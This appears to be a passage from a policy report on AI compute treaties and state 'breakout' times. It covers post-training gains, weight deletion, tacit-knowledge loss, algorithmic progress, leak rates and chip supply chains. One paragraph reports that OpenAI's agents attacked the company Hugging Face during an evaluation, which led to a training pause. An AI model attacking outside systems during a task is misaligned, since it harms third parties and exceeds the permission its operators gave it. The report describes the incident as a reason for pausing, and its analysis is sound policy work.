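These techniques help with different tasks, so their benefits are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a common measure, the *compute-equivalent gain*, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). If a model trained with compute C performs as well after an improvement as an unimproved model trained with compute C′, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means the improvement raised performance on that test as much as using five times the training compute would have.

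In one example, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 answers to each mathematical word problem, and a second model, trained to judge answers, chose which one to submit. This system beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the improvement was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26-fold. Training the judge used about 0.05% of the pretraining compute, but each submitted answer then took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

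| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost (share of pretraining) | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | over 9 | none | 10 times |
| Scaffolding that plans, tests and retries | over 10 | none | 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
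| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations | about 10 | 2.5% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5 in science, over 67 in maths | 10% | unchanged |

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and some above 20, while fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single figure, because they ran no experiments and worked from published results, which often gave only a lower bound. A gain can also look enormous when extra training barely improves results on the chosen test. For one model on competition mathematics, their formula gives 1.2 million, and they suspect the formula fails there. They also expect diminishing returns from combining techniques.

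Developers have already built tool use and step-by-step reasoning into nearly all the leading models, so a state that holds a 2026 model can't get those gains again. A breakout estimate depends on how much improvement is left.

### Reasoning models

The clearest later case is GPT-5, whose final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found reinforcement learning methods that let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, the cost falls from $200 million for pretraining plus $2 million for post-training to $20 million plus $2 million, about a ninefold saving.

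Epoch AI's 2026 data on model capability, scored with the ECI, show how loosely performance now follows training compute.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open weights) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched Grok 4 with about a ninetieth of the compute. Epoch AI labels the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, and the uncertainty ranges of the last three scores overlap. Data and model design also improved, so post-training can't explain all of the gains. Still, the comparison suggests that a cap on pretraining compute only weakly limits capability.

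The gains that take little extra compute should run out, though. Tripling post-training compute adds little when it is 1% of the total, but a lot once post-training uses as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected in September 2025 that this growth could not last much more than a year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to major investment in both pretraining and reinforcement learning, which is consistent with that prediction.

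A breakout therefore saves most when the starting model has had little post-training. Six days of chip time would also take longer than six calendar days. Epoch AI points out that post-training takes a lot of experimentation and well-designed training tasks, and that both get slower with larger models. It thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model for GPT-5 partly because the company lacked the time, compute or data to do as much post-training on a model as large as GPT-4.5.

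### What scaffolding adds

Improving the scaffolding can be quicker still, because the weights stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that an AI must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 Astra scored 62.7% with standard scaffolding and 99.9% with scaffolding that uses OpenAI's own context management. The standard scaffolding carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations.

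Those best scores came from different reasoning settings. With both set to "high", the scores were 54.8% and 99.9%, and the higher-scoring run cost less than half as much. Longer reasoning helped a lot in the standard harness, where Astra went from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum, though oddly it scored 35.2% with effort set to none. Reasoning effort hardly mattered with OpenAI's context management, where TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with effort set to none.

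OpenAI had already seen the effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history. The official harness had discarded the reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. OpenAI trains its models to work with their reasoning intact, so much of this gain is ability the model already had.

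Breakout estimates could be wrong if inspectors test a permitted model in a plain set-up, because they could greatly underestimate what its owner could get from it the same day. The newsletter Interconnects similarly complains that comparisons of open and closed models run coding tasks in a simple loop instead of the scaffolding the models were trained in.

Other scaffolding improves performance more but costs more to run. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 25 ARC-AGI-3 games. Scaffolding specialised for the benchmark raised its score from 27.6% to 53.2% at high effort, for about seven times the cost, and from 50.5% to 71.1% at extra-high effort, for about four times the cost. Changing a single instruction about when the model should hand back control added seven points at high effort but only two at extra-high.

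None of this shows how much closer a state would get to automated AI research. ARC Prize says its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and that a near-perfect score isn't proof of general intelligence. Research projects are long and poorly defined, and measured gains on more realistic work are smaller. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), researchers applied reinforcement learning to an open model with 35 billion parameters, using 2,699 training tasks, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Its success rate rose by 5.8 to 9.4 percentage points, depending on the scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools). Before reinforcement learning, the model scored between 57.2% and 64.0%, depending on which of three scaffolds it used, so the choice of scaffold mattered about as much as the training. The researchers also found signs that gains made with one scaffold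 may not carry over to another.

Post-training also still needed skilled people, at least in early 2026. *PostTrainBench* (2026) asked AI agents to post-train other models on their own. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17%, and three open models scored between 7% and 9%, near or below the scores of the base models before post-training. Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025, and the newest models may do much better. If they do, a small team could carry out this kind of breakout.

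### Limits on post-training and use

A regime that monitors only large training runs would miss most of these improvements, as Davidson and colleagues warned in 2023. Scher and colleagues address this with the separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. Their draft counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, so a state can't resume an old pretraining run by calling it something else. They think it is feasible to prevent large modifications even to models anyone can download.

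How tight the limit is depends on the model. For gpt-oss-120B, it is about 2% of the original training compute. Most of the fine-tuning in the 2023 survey would fit under it, and several of the techniques that use the least compute would fall below 10^22 FLOP, where the draft requires no approval. For a model the size of Grok 4, the limit is 0.02% of the original training compute. Grok 4 cost around $500 million, which works out to roughly 10^18 FLOP per dollar. At that price, the $2 million of post-training in Epoch AI's illustration buys 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twenty times the limit. Even if reinforcement learning gets only a sixth as many FLOP per dollar, the same spending would exceed the limit more than threefold. So the rule would stop serious reinforcement learning on frontier models, provided inspectors add up successive runs on the same model.

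In an open breakout, the limit helps only by keeping the starting model weaker. Once a state stops obeying, 100,000 H100e can perform 10^23 FLOP in under three hours. The draft's definition of frontier methods also excludes methods that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting, so a state could keep improving its scaffolding throughout the agreement.

Limiting *inference*, the computation used to run a model, would cover some of what the training limits miss. It would do little against a state that wants a single answer, since even 200 times the usual computation for one answer is small. It could matter more for automated research, which needs many copies working at once. Chips that can run 100,000 copies of a model can run only 1,250 if scaffolding makes each copy use 80 times as much computation. Scher and colleagues leave out inference limits because such limits would be more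 invasive, but would want them once a model could substantially automate AI development.

They do propose monitoring workloads, beginning with whether chips are training a model or running one. The two are hard to tell apart during reinforcement learning, because a model generating attempts at a task looks a lot like one serving customers. Inspectors could instead check whether the weights are changing, for example by comparing the running model with a registered copy. For now, this requires people on site. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop chips that could reliably report their own use.

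The remaining option is to leave a margin for later improvements. Davidson and colleagues recommend treating a model's measured abilities as a lower bound and applying safeguards before those abilities reach the level that causes concern. If modern post-training improves a model as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like an older one trained with 10^25. A cap meant to hold models to what 10^24 FLOP used to achieve would then have to be 10^23 FLOP.

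### Deleting weights and the floor set by open models

Deleting existing models would make a state start its breakout from weaker ones, and its rivals could no longer train on the deleted models' output. The September 2026 essay that proposes a breakout time of two to three years favours deletion for the strongest models, because the companies that own them have kept the weights private. The essay treats deletion and chip limits as partial substitutes. For illustration, permitting GPT-6 with a given number of chips might leave the same breakout time as permitting only the weaker Fable 5.0 with twice as many, but nobody has calculated the actual trade-off.

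Verifying deletion would be very hard, because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a single drive. A state that kept a secret copy would begin its breakout from the old frontier, while everyone else planned as if it had to start from further back.

A party that honestly deletes its models can still download the best open-weight model. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 index points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Because progress comes in jumps, a lag of a few months can correspond to a large gap in points.

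The lag is longer on other measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, from October 2026, and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning. An online comparison of public and private benchmarks concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though its data were imperfect.

At today's pace, deleting every closed model more capable than the best open ones would undo roughly four to seven months of progress. A state attempting breakout might need longer to regain it, because the lag reflects competition among companies whose chip stocks are growing. If research speed follows the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, a state with a quarter of the leaders' compute would take twice as long, or eight to fourteen months.

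The floor set by published models is also high enough to matter for security. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.ai, had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but not yet in users' browsers into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The floor will keep rising until an agreement stops new releases. Epoch AI's review of 2025 judged that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year. Deleting models would therefore keep more of its benefit if publication stopped first. If someone still published a model above the permitted level, the essay proposes reducing the number of chips that any one party may hold.

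## What happens to know-how and algorithms during a pause

An agreement can fix the number of chips and require models to be deleted, but researchers' knowledge keeps changing while it is in force. People who stop building frontier models may lose some of their skill, which would lengthen breakout time. If research continues, methods may improve or leak, which would shorten it. Most of the evidence on lost skill comes from weapons programmes. There are direct estimates of improvements in methods, but they differ by a factor of twenty.

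### Skills that documents leave out

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that nuclear weapons can, in a qualified sense, be uninvented. *Explicit knowledge* can be stored in documents and computer files. *Tacit knowledge*, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle, exists only in people, who pass it on by working alongside others. If weapons design stopped for perhaps two generations, the physics would survive in textbooks, but the tacit knowledge could die with the last designers. A state that wanted the bomb again would then have to partly reinvent it.

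The wartime Los Alamos laboratory shows how much the written physics left out. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, thought that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems of bomb design. The laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000 less than three years after it opened, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, a 1996 book that includes a version of the article. Much of the extra work was engineering that the physicists had expected to be simple.

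The two authors also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. Interviewees thought a new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, and that the country had only about fifty to seventy good designers in the late 1980s. One had tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design and found that he couldn't. Many of the interviewees were resisting a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to stress how hard design skill is to pass on, and MacKenzie allows for that.

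The spread of the bomb is more independent evidence. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that copying it took four years, slightly longer than the Americans took to build the original. But the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war, so missing skills can't explain all four years. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, could read Los Alamos's files and still had no successful test until March 1955, two and a half years after it opened. But it had deliberately chosen new designs, and other countries' first tests all seem to have worked.

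MacKenzie accepts that a later programme would have advantages over the first. Its scientists would know that a bomb was possible, could learn related skills from nuclear power and conventional explosives, and might settle for a cruder weapon. He compares the need for tacit knowledge to friction because it slows reinvention, perhaps enough for others to detect the effort before it succeeds. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, along with its materials and institutions.

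### Fogbank and Soviet anthrax

A well-known case of lost know-how is Fogbank, a classified material used in some American warheads. Around 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the weapons, needed more of it to refurbish the W76 submarine warhead. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the agency had kept few records of the process in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained. The first refurbished warhead came a year late, and the production problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix the process, $23 million for a substitute material and $24 million to keep an idle assembly plant ready.

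The batches failed because modern purification removed more of an impurity that the original process had relied on. The impurity changed the material's structure, and a later step depended on that change. The original team could not have recorded this or passed it on, because they did not know it.

NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it conceded only that losing experienced staff had made it harder to build a new production line. The Center thought that poor planning and management mattered at least as much, and the dates support this view. NNSA had planned to spend two years relearning the process in a new building. The building opened about a year late, around March 2006, and good material came out in spring 2008, so relearning took about as long as planned. GAO notes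 that the building's delay matches the warhead's almost exactly.

Studies of the Soviet biological weapons programme found the same dependence on people. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes the transfer of an anthrax weapon from a military laboratory at Sverdlovsk to a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The new plant had the written procedures, a large budget and experienced staff from elsewhere in the programme, but still needed several years to reproduce the product. Secrecy added to the delay because people in different parts of the programme weren't allowed to discuss their work.

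### How much AI researchers would forget

Training a frontier model takes tacit skill too. Engineers have to judge whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a run a thousand times larger, and keep a huge cluster working when some of its chips fail. They probably learn this from earlier training runs, much as weapons designers learned from explosive tests.

AI developers keep far more of their knowledge in files than nuclear weapons builders did. Soviet engineers learned what to build from Klaus Fuchs's description of the bomb, but they still had to learn how to cast and machine it. A training program saved today will run again on the same chips, and the logs of past experiments record many of the choices that failed. Published papers preserve some knowledge too, although companies publish less than they know.

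Old software becomes harder to use. After nuclear testing ended, the American weapons laboratories tried to train a new generation on simulations, make sense of test data from the 1950s and 1960s, and convert computer codes written for older machines (Gusterson 2005). A state that returned to frontier training after ten years would have similar work to do, because its chips would be new and the people who wrote the code might have moved on.

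How much skill fades also depends on what the agreement permits. Under Plan A, companies keep training larger models inside audited data centres, so their skills should fade little. The draft by Scher and colleagues would stop frontier training and restrict research, but companies could still run existing models for customers and train small ones. That work would preserve much of the engineering skill, just as nuclear power preserves some of the skills a weapons programme needs. Experience of running very large training clusters would be lost first. But someone who ran one in 2026 would be only five years out of practice in 2031, whereas MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument requires a gap long enough for people to retire and die.

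AI systems now store know-how too. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the 1990s, MacKenzie regarded tacit knowledge as a major barrier to putting human skill into machines. Programmers then mostly had to write the rules down, whereas today's models learn from examples and so can pick up skills that nobody has written down. Skills stored in a saved model aren't lost when experts retire, and a state can run as many copies of the model as its chips allow.

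The 80% figure comes from Anthropic and measures code, not decisions about what to try. The poor results of AI agents at post-training in early 2026 suggest that humans still supplied much of that judgement then. The human share may also shrink faster because engineers use these tools. MacKenzie cites the political scientist Gene Rochlin, who argued that crews of highly automated warships lose the understanding that comes from constantly interpreting the data themselves. If engineers now lose practice because Claude writes their code, and an agreement then deletes the strongest models, they would have to work without those models while out of practice. Deletion might therefore lengthen breakout time by more than the months of progress it removes, but a secret copy of the weights or a good open model would cancel much of the extra delay.

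Nobody has measured how quickly a team's skill at frontier training fades. The United States took two years to relearn how to make Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, about fifteen years after production had stopped and with most of the plant gone. For a pause of three to five years in which the researchers stay in the field and the code survives, the delay from lost skill seems more likely to be a few months.

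### The pauses of summer 2026

Two AI companies paused some of their training in 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in training on its higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks.

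In both cases, the length of the pause depended on how long the companies took to improve safeguards, not on any need to rebuild a team or a cluster. This is reasonable evidence that a developer can restart within days if its staff, chips and code are all still in place. A state planning a breakout from a short or loosely enforced pause would be in the same position.

The pauses were far too short to show how skills decay. They lasted a few weeks, whereas a weapons designer takes five years to train. They were also partial, because each company stopped only certain kinds of training while its researchers kept their jobs and other work continued. Evidence of decay would have to come from a developer that stopped frontier training for years and then tried to resume, and no leading developer has done that.

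### How fast methods improve

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of five to fourteen months. That is a factor of about 2.8 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated a factor of about 6 a year, with a range from 1 to 50. The same month MIRI estimated a factor of 16 to 60 for *catch-up* progress, which compares the first model to reach a level of performance with later models that reach it using less compute.

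For each rate, the last column of the table gives the number of years until a run at Scher and colleagues' cap of 10^24 FLOP could match a model that originally needed 10^26.

| Estimate | Fall in compute needed per year | Years until 10^24 FLOP does the work of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3 times | 4.2 |
| Epoch AI, central estimate | about 6 times | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, range | 1 to 50 times | 1.2 to never |
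| MIRI, catch-up | 16 to 60 times | 1.1 to 1.7 |

The draft treaty uses the threefold figure, so by MIRI's own later estimate the cap would lose its effect more than twice as fast.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as performance. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which mainly reflects pretraining. Today's models are judged on mathematics, coding and reasoning, where post-training has brought large gains for little extra compute. An estimate that includes those gains will be higher, and one that covers only recent years will give them more weight.

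Catch-up estimates also include the compute a follower saves by copying the leader. The follower's total excludes the leader's compute, so some of the apparent improvement in algorithms comes from that compute.

The choice of starting model also affects the estimate. In Epoch AI's figures from the previous section, Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 six months later with about a ninetieth of the compute, which extrapolates to a factor of more than 7,000 per year. Starting instead from GPT-5, which scored slightly higher than Kimi and came out five months before it, gives a factor of about 340 per year. Neither is a credible rate of algorithmic progress. Grok 4 was inefficient for its score, the compute figures are rough, and extrapolating from short intervals magnifies both problems. MIRI's range is less extreme, but any estimate that starts from the first model to reach a capability level has some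 of the same bias, because that model is rarely efficient.

The rate of progress to assume during a pause depends on the capabilities a state is trying to reach. A state trying to match pre-agreement models could progress at the catch-up rate for a while, since the methods and perhaps the models' output are still available. To go beyond those models, it would have to find new methods itself, so the lower estimates are a better guide. Catch-up progress should also slow as the pause goes on, because followers run out of things to copy once the leaders stop.

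All of these rates come from years in which spending on chips and researchers grew quickly. A pause that restricted both would slow progress, though nobody can confidently predict by how much. Even at 1.5 times a year, ten years of progress would cut the compute requirement by a factor of 58. A few months of relearning wouldn't offset that for a state short of chips, so any long pause in which research continues would probably shorten breakout time.

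### How much would leak to covert projects

Better methods speed up a covert project only if the project can obtain them. One of Plan A's authors estimated how much of the progress made under the deal would reach covert projects at three levels of secrecy. With *total research transparency*, training code and algorithms are public, while model weights and some data stay secret. With *filtered transparency*, selected auditors and researchers work for long periods in sealed sites and release only agreed, safety-relevant information. *Algorithmic security* seals the sites almost completely, and outsiders get at most an occasional yes-or-no signal.

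| Level of secrecy | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | Total progress leaked | Safety-relevant information reaching the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The totals assume that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. Algorithms and data leak at the rate in the first column of figures, while a covert project gains the benefit of training compute only by stealing the weights. For total transparency, this gives 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 10%, or about 38%. The original table labels the first column of figures as the share *defended*, but the totals are correct only if it is the share that leaks.

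Every input is a judgement, and the totals depend heavily on the even split. If algorithms and data produced 80% of progress, the totals would be 56%, 38% and 11%. If they produced 20%, the totals would be 21%, 10% and 3%. Plan A aims for the second case by letting computing power grow while holding back algorithms, because guards can watch chips more easily than ideas.

The covert project in the scenario described earlier needed fourteen years to make one year of racing-speed progress. Leaks from legal projects could shorten that time. If the legal projects make the same progress evenly over ten years and the covert project receives the leaked share as it appears, then by a rough calculation it would need about nine years under total transparency, ten and a half under filtered transparency, and thirteen under algorithmic security.

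The plan's author still prefers a good deal of transparency, so that outside experts could check safety decisions and smaller companies could compete with the leaders. The author thinks the risk from leaks can stay very low if the rules keep algorithmic progress slow and covert projects are tiny or likely to be caught. Secrecy does much less against an open breakout, because a party that leaves the deal already knows its own methods. Only slower research, or the loss of people who know how to use those methods, would leave it further from its goal.

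## Chip production as a limit on long breakouts

A state that can finish its training run in ten days needs only the chips it already has. But if a state gave up most of its chips under the agreement, or if its target is very large, a breakout could take two or three years. The chips that factories make during that time may then matter more than the ones the state started with.

### From wafer to server

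An AI chip begins as a silicon wafer. A chip plant, or *fab*, prints circuits on the wafer, using extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light for the finest patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the EUV machines. The fab then cuts the finished wafer into *logic dies*, the parts that do the arithmetic. Memory companies separately stack memory chips into *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the dies busy. *Advanced packaging* joins the dies and memory into one unit. Most AI chips use a TSMC packaging method called CoWoS. Manufacturers then build the chips into servers, which data-centre owners install and connect to power.

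| Step | When it happens | Who controls it | AI's share of supply in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | about 16 weeks before shipment | TSMC (about 90%) | about 12% |
| High-bandwidth memory | at least 8 weeks before | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | over 90% |
| Advanced packaging | about 8 weeks before | mostly TSMC | over 90% |
| Installation and power | about 13 weeks after | data-centre owners | – |

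The timings before shipment and the shares come from Epoch AI, which counted only the four largest chip designers. The last row uses the one-quarter lag between sale and operation that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* assumes. In total, a die takes about seven months to become part of a working server.

Chip production takes longer if the factories must be built first. A new fab takes two or three years to build in Taiwan and longer elsewhere. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Adding power capacity is also slow, since gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

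Converting a fab is much quicker than building one. Phone processors and AI dies are made on the same kinds of production line, so a government that controlled a leading fab could switch it to AI dies mainly by changing the designs it prints. If AI chips use only 12% of advanced logic capacity, output could in principle rise about eightfold without new fabs, but shortages of packaging and memory would limit production long before that.

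Packaging capacity can grow quickly, though. Industry estimates used by Epoch AI put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at roughly 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 two years later. So a state with TSMC's help might double its AI chip output in a year or so, but probably couldn't increase it eightfold.

Memory looks like the harder constraint. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* calls high-bandwidth memory perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025, when a Micron executive described the worst mismatch of supply and demand in 25 years in the industry. Epoch AI found that by May 2026 memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of an AI chip's component cost. In August 2026 SK Hynix forecast that the shortage would last through 2030. Memory makers benefit if customers believe this, since it supports high prices and long contracts, but buyers are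 behaving as if it were true. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta reportedly pressed Micron for as much memory as it could deliver, at any price.

### The stock equation

The number of chips available at any point in a breakout is

stock at time t = starting stock + production − losses.

The simplest case is the world as a whole, where about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. The five largest chip designers shipped about 4.5 million of these in the last quarter of that year, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, 2026 sales would be about 33 million H100e, bringing the stock to about 53 million by the end of the year.

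Google's TPU shipments provide a check on the trend. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of these chips in the third quarter of 2026. That would be 22% of the quarter's output on this projection, almost the same as Google's share in late 2025. Output also seems to be ahead of earlier expectations. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) projected a stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025 and 40 million a year later.

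Starting with 53 million, the next two years look like this:

| Time after the end of 2026 | Made if output stays at its late-2026 rate | Made if output keeps growing 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 23 million | 32 million |
| 12 months | 45 million | 83 million |
| 24 months | 90 million | 290 million |

New production overtakes the starting stock after about 14 months if output stays flat and about 9 months if it keeps growing. New chips take longer to overtake the original ones in total computation, about 28 months with flat output and 16 with growing output, because the original chips have been running throughout. Installation would add about a quarter to all of these times.

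The starting stock of chips matters most in a breakout of less than a year, while production probably matters more in one that lasts over two years.

The growing case may overstate how much computing power a breakout state could gain. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing, though they aren't statistically significant. Dean expected limits on wafer production to slow growth in the number of chips after 2027, from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. With better designs adding 1.35-fold, total computing power produced would still grow about 1.7-fold a year. Electricity could be a limit even sooner. At Dean's figure of 550 watts per H100e for 2027, running the chips from a year of flat output would take about 25 GW of new power supply.

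Chip losses hardly affect the calculation while output is growing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract retired chips, because recent shipments make up most of the stock. Epoch AI estimates that chips typically last three to six years. In the worst case, if every chip failed at exactly three years, the chips sold in 2022 and 2023 would be lost by the end of 2026. For Nvidia and Google, those came to about 1.6 million H100e according to Epoch AI's quarterly table, or 3% of the stock.

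If chip production stopped after 2026, losses would eliminate the whole stock by some time between the end of 2029 and the end of 2032. The stock could last longer if owners ran the chips gently, and they would have a reason to, since the old chips wouldn't become obsolete. Companies now replace chips partly because better ones arrive.

### China's separate supply chain

No single state could count on the world's chip output during a breakout. The United States designs most AI chips but depends on TSMC's plants in Taiwan to make them and mostly on Korean companies for memory. China can't count on any of these suppliers, because American and allied export controls already restrict what it can buy. In a breakout it would have to rely on its own factories, so their output is a better guide to a long Chinese breakout than world output.

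China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, has no extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, because the Dutch government has blocked their export to China since 2019. It uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and ruins more chips. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40% of Huawei's AI dies worked, double the share a year earlier. The US House Select Committee on the CCP wrote in 2026 that China still couldn't make chips at scale on a 5-nanometre process, which TSMC already uses for AI chips. But it noted reports that Chinese fabs were upgrading their DUV machines well enough to sustain 7-nanometre production, and that the chipmaker Huali was preparing a 7-nanometre line in Shanghai.

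Estimates of Huawei's output differ a lot. The committee cites American officials who thought that Huawei could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. If all of them were Ascend 910Cs, its leading chip that year, they would equal about 150,000 H100e. The figures in Voronoi's comparison put Huawei's output at 132,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025 alone, or about 170,000 910Cs.

| Assumption about Huawei's output | H100e in 2026 |
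|---|---|
| Officials' 2025 ceiling still holds | 150,000 |
| Output stays at its rate in late 2025 | 530,000 |
| Output grows as fast as the world's | 970,000 |

These are extrapolations, and the highest is more than six times the lowest. Even the highest is only about 3% of projected world output for the year.

Part of the disagreement may come from dies made by TSMC rather than SMIC. TSMC produced nearly three million for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, which passed them to Huawei. Each 910C uses two dies, so that batch would be enough for almost 1.5 million chips, or about 1.1 million H100e. Sales that drew on this stockpile would make Huawei's output look higher than its domestic suppliers could sustain in a breakout.

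China's production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also limited. According to the committee, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main memory maker, hadn't reached mass production of HBM, and the country had virtually no domestic supply. China seems to have prepared for this. In the last quarter of 2024, buyers other than the big AI chip designers took about 38% of the world's HBM, which Epoch AI considers consistent with reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling before new controls. When the stockpile runs out, Huawei's output could fall to the level that CXMT's HBM supply allows.

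The stock equation gives a rough upper limit on China's chip stock if it has to rely on Huawei alone. With constant output, the stock eventually settles at yearly output times chip lifespan, whatever its starting size. If Huawei makes 530,000 H100e a year and chips last three to six years, the stock settles at 1.6 to 3.2 million H100e. At the officials' ceiling on output, it settles at only 0.5 to 0.9 million. Chinese companies already held more than that at the end of 2025, about 1.16 million H100e excluding smuggled chips, according to an Epoch AI estimate in the newsletter post *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News*. Other Chinese designers also make AI chips, so the true limits would be somewhat higher.

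Those ceilings would rise if China's chip factories improved, and China is spending heavily to improve them. It bought $38 billion of products and services from foreign chip-equipment companies in 2024, and its share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he aimed for more than 70% self-sufficiency across the whole chip supply chain by 2028. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that such claims deserve to be taken seriously and that export controls can at best slow China down. But the foreign machines already in China need spare parts, software updates and often foreign engineers. If suppliers withdrew all of these when a breakout began, Chinese output might fall before it rose.

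For an agreement signed today, then, Chinese factories are a minor concern over one year. They would matter a great deal over ten.

### Monitored, idle or dismantled factories

An agreement could let chip factories run under inspection, shut them but leave the machines in place, or dismantle them. None of these would delay a state that already holds enough chips for its target. Controls on factories add breakout time only when combined with limits on existing chips, or years later, once those chips have worn out.

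The negotiators of the Iran deal faced the same choice over centrifuges. The deal let Iran keep its manufacturing capability under inspection and required it to put about 13,000 surplus centrifuges in sealed storage, for use only as spares. Inspectors were to monitor production of rotor tubes and bellows, the centrifuge's precision parts, for twenty years. In February 2021 Iran cut off inspectors' access to recordings from the surveillance cameras, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras. The IAEA then lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making and couldn't later recover the missing information.

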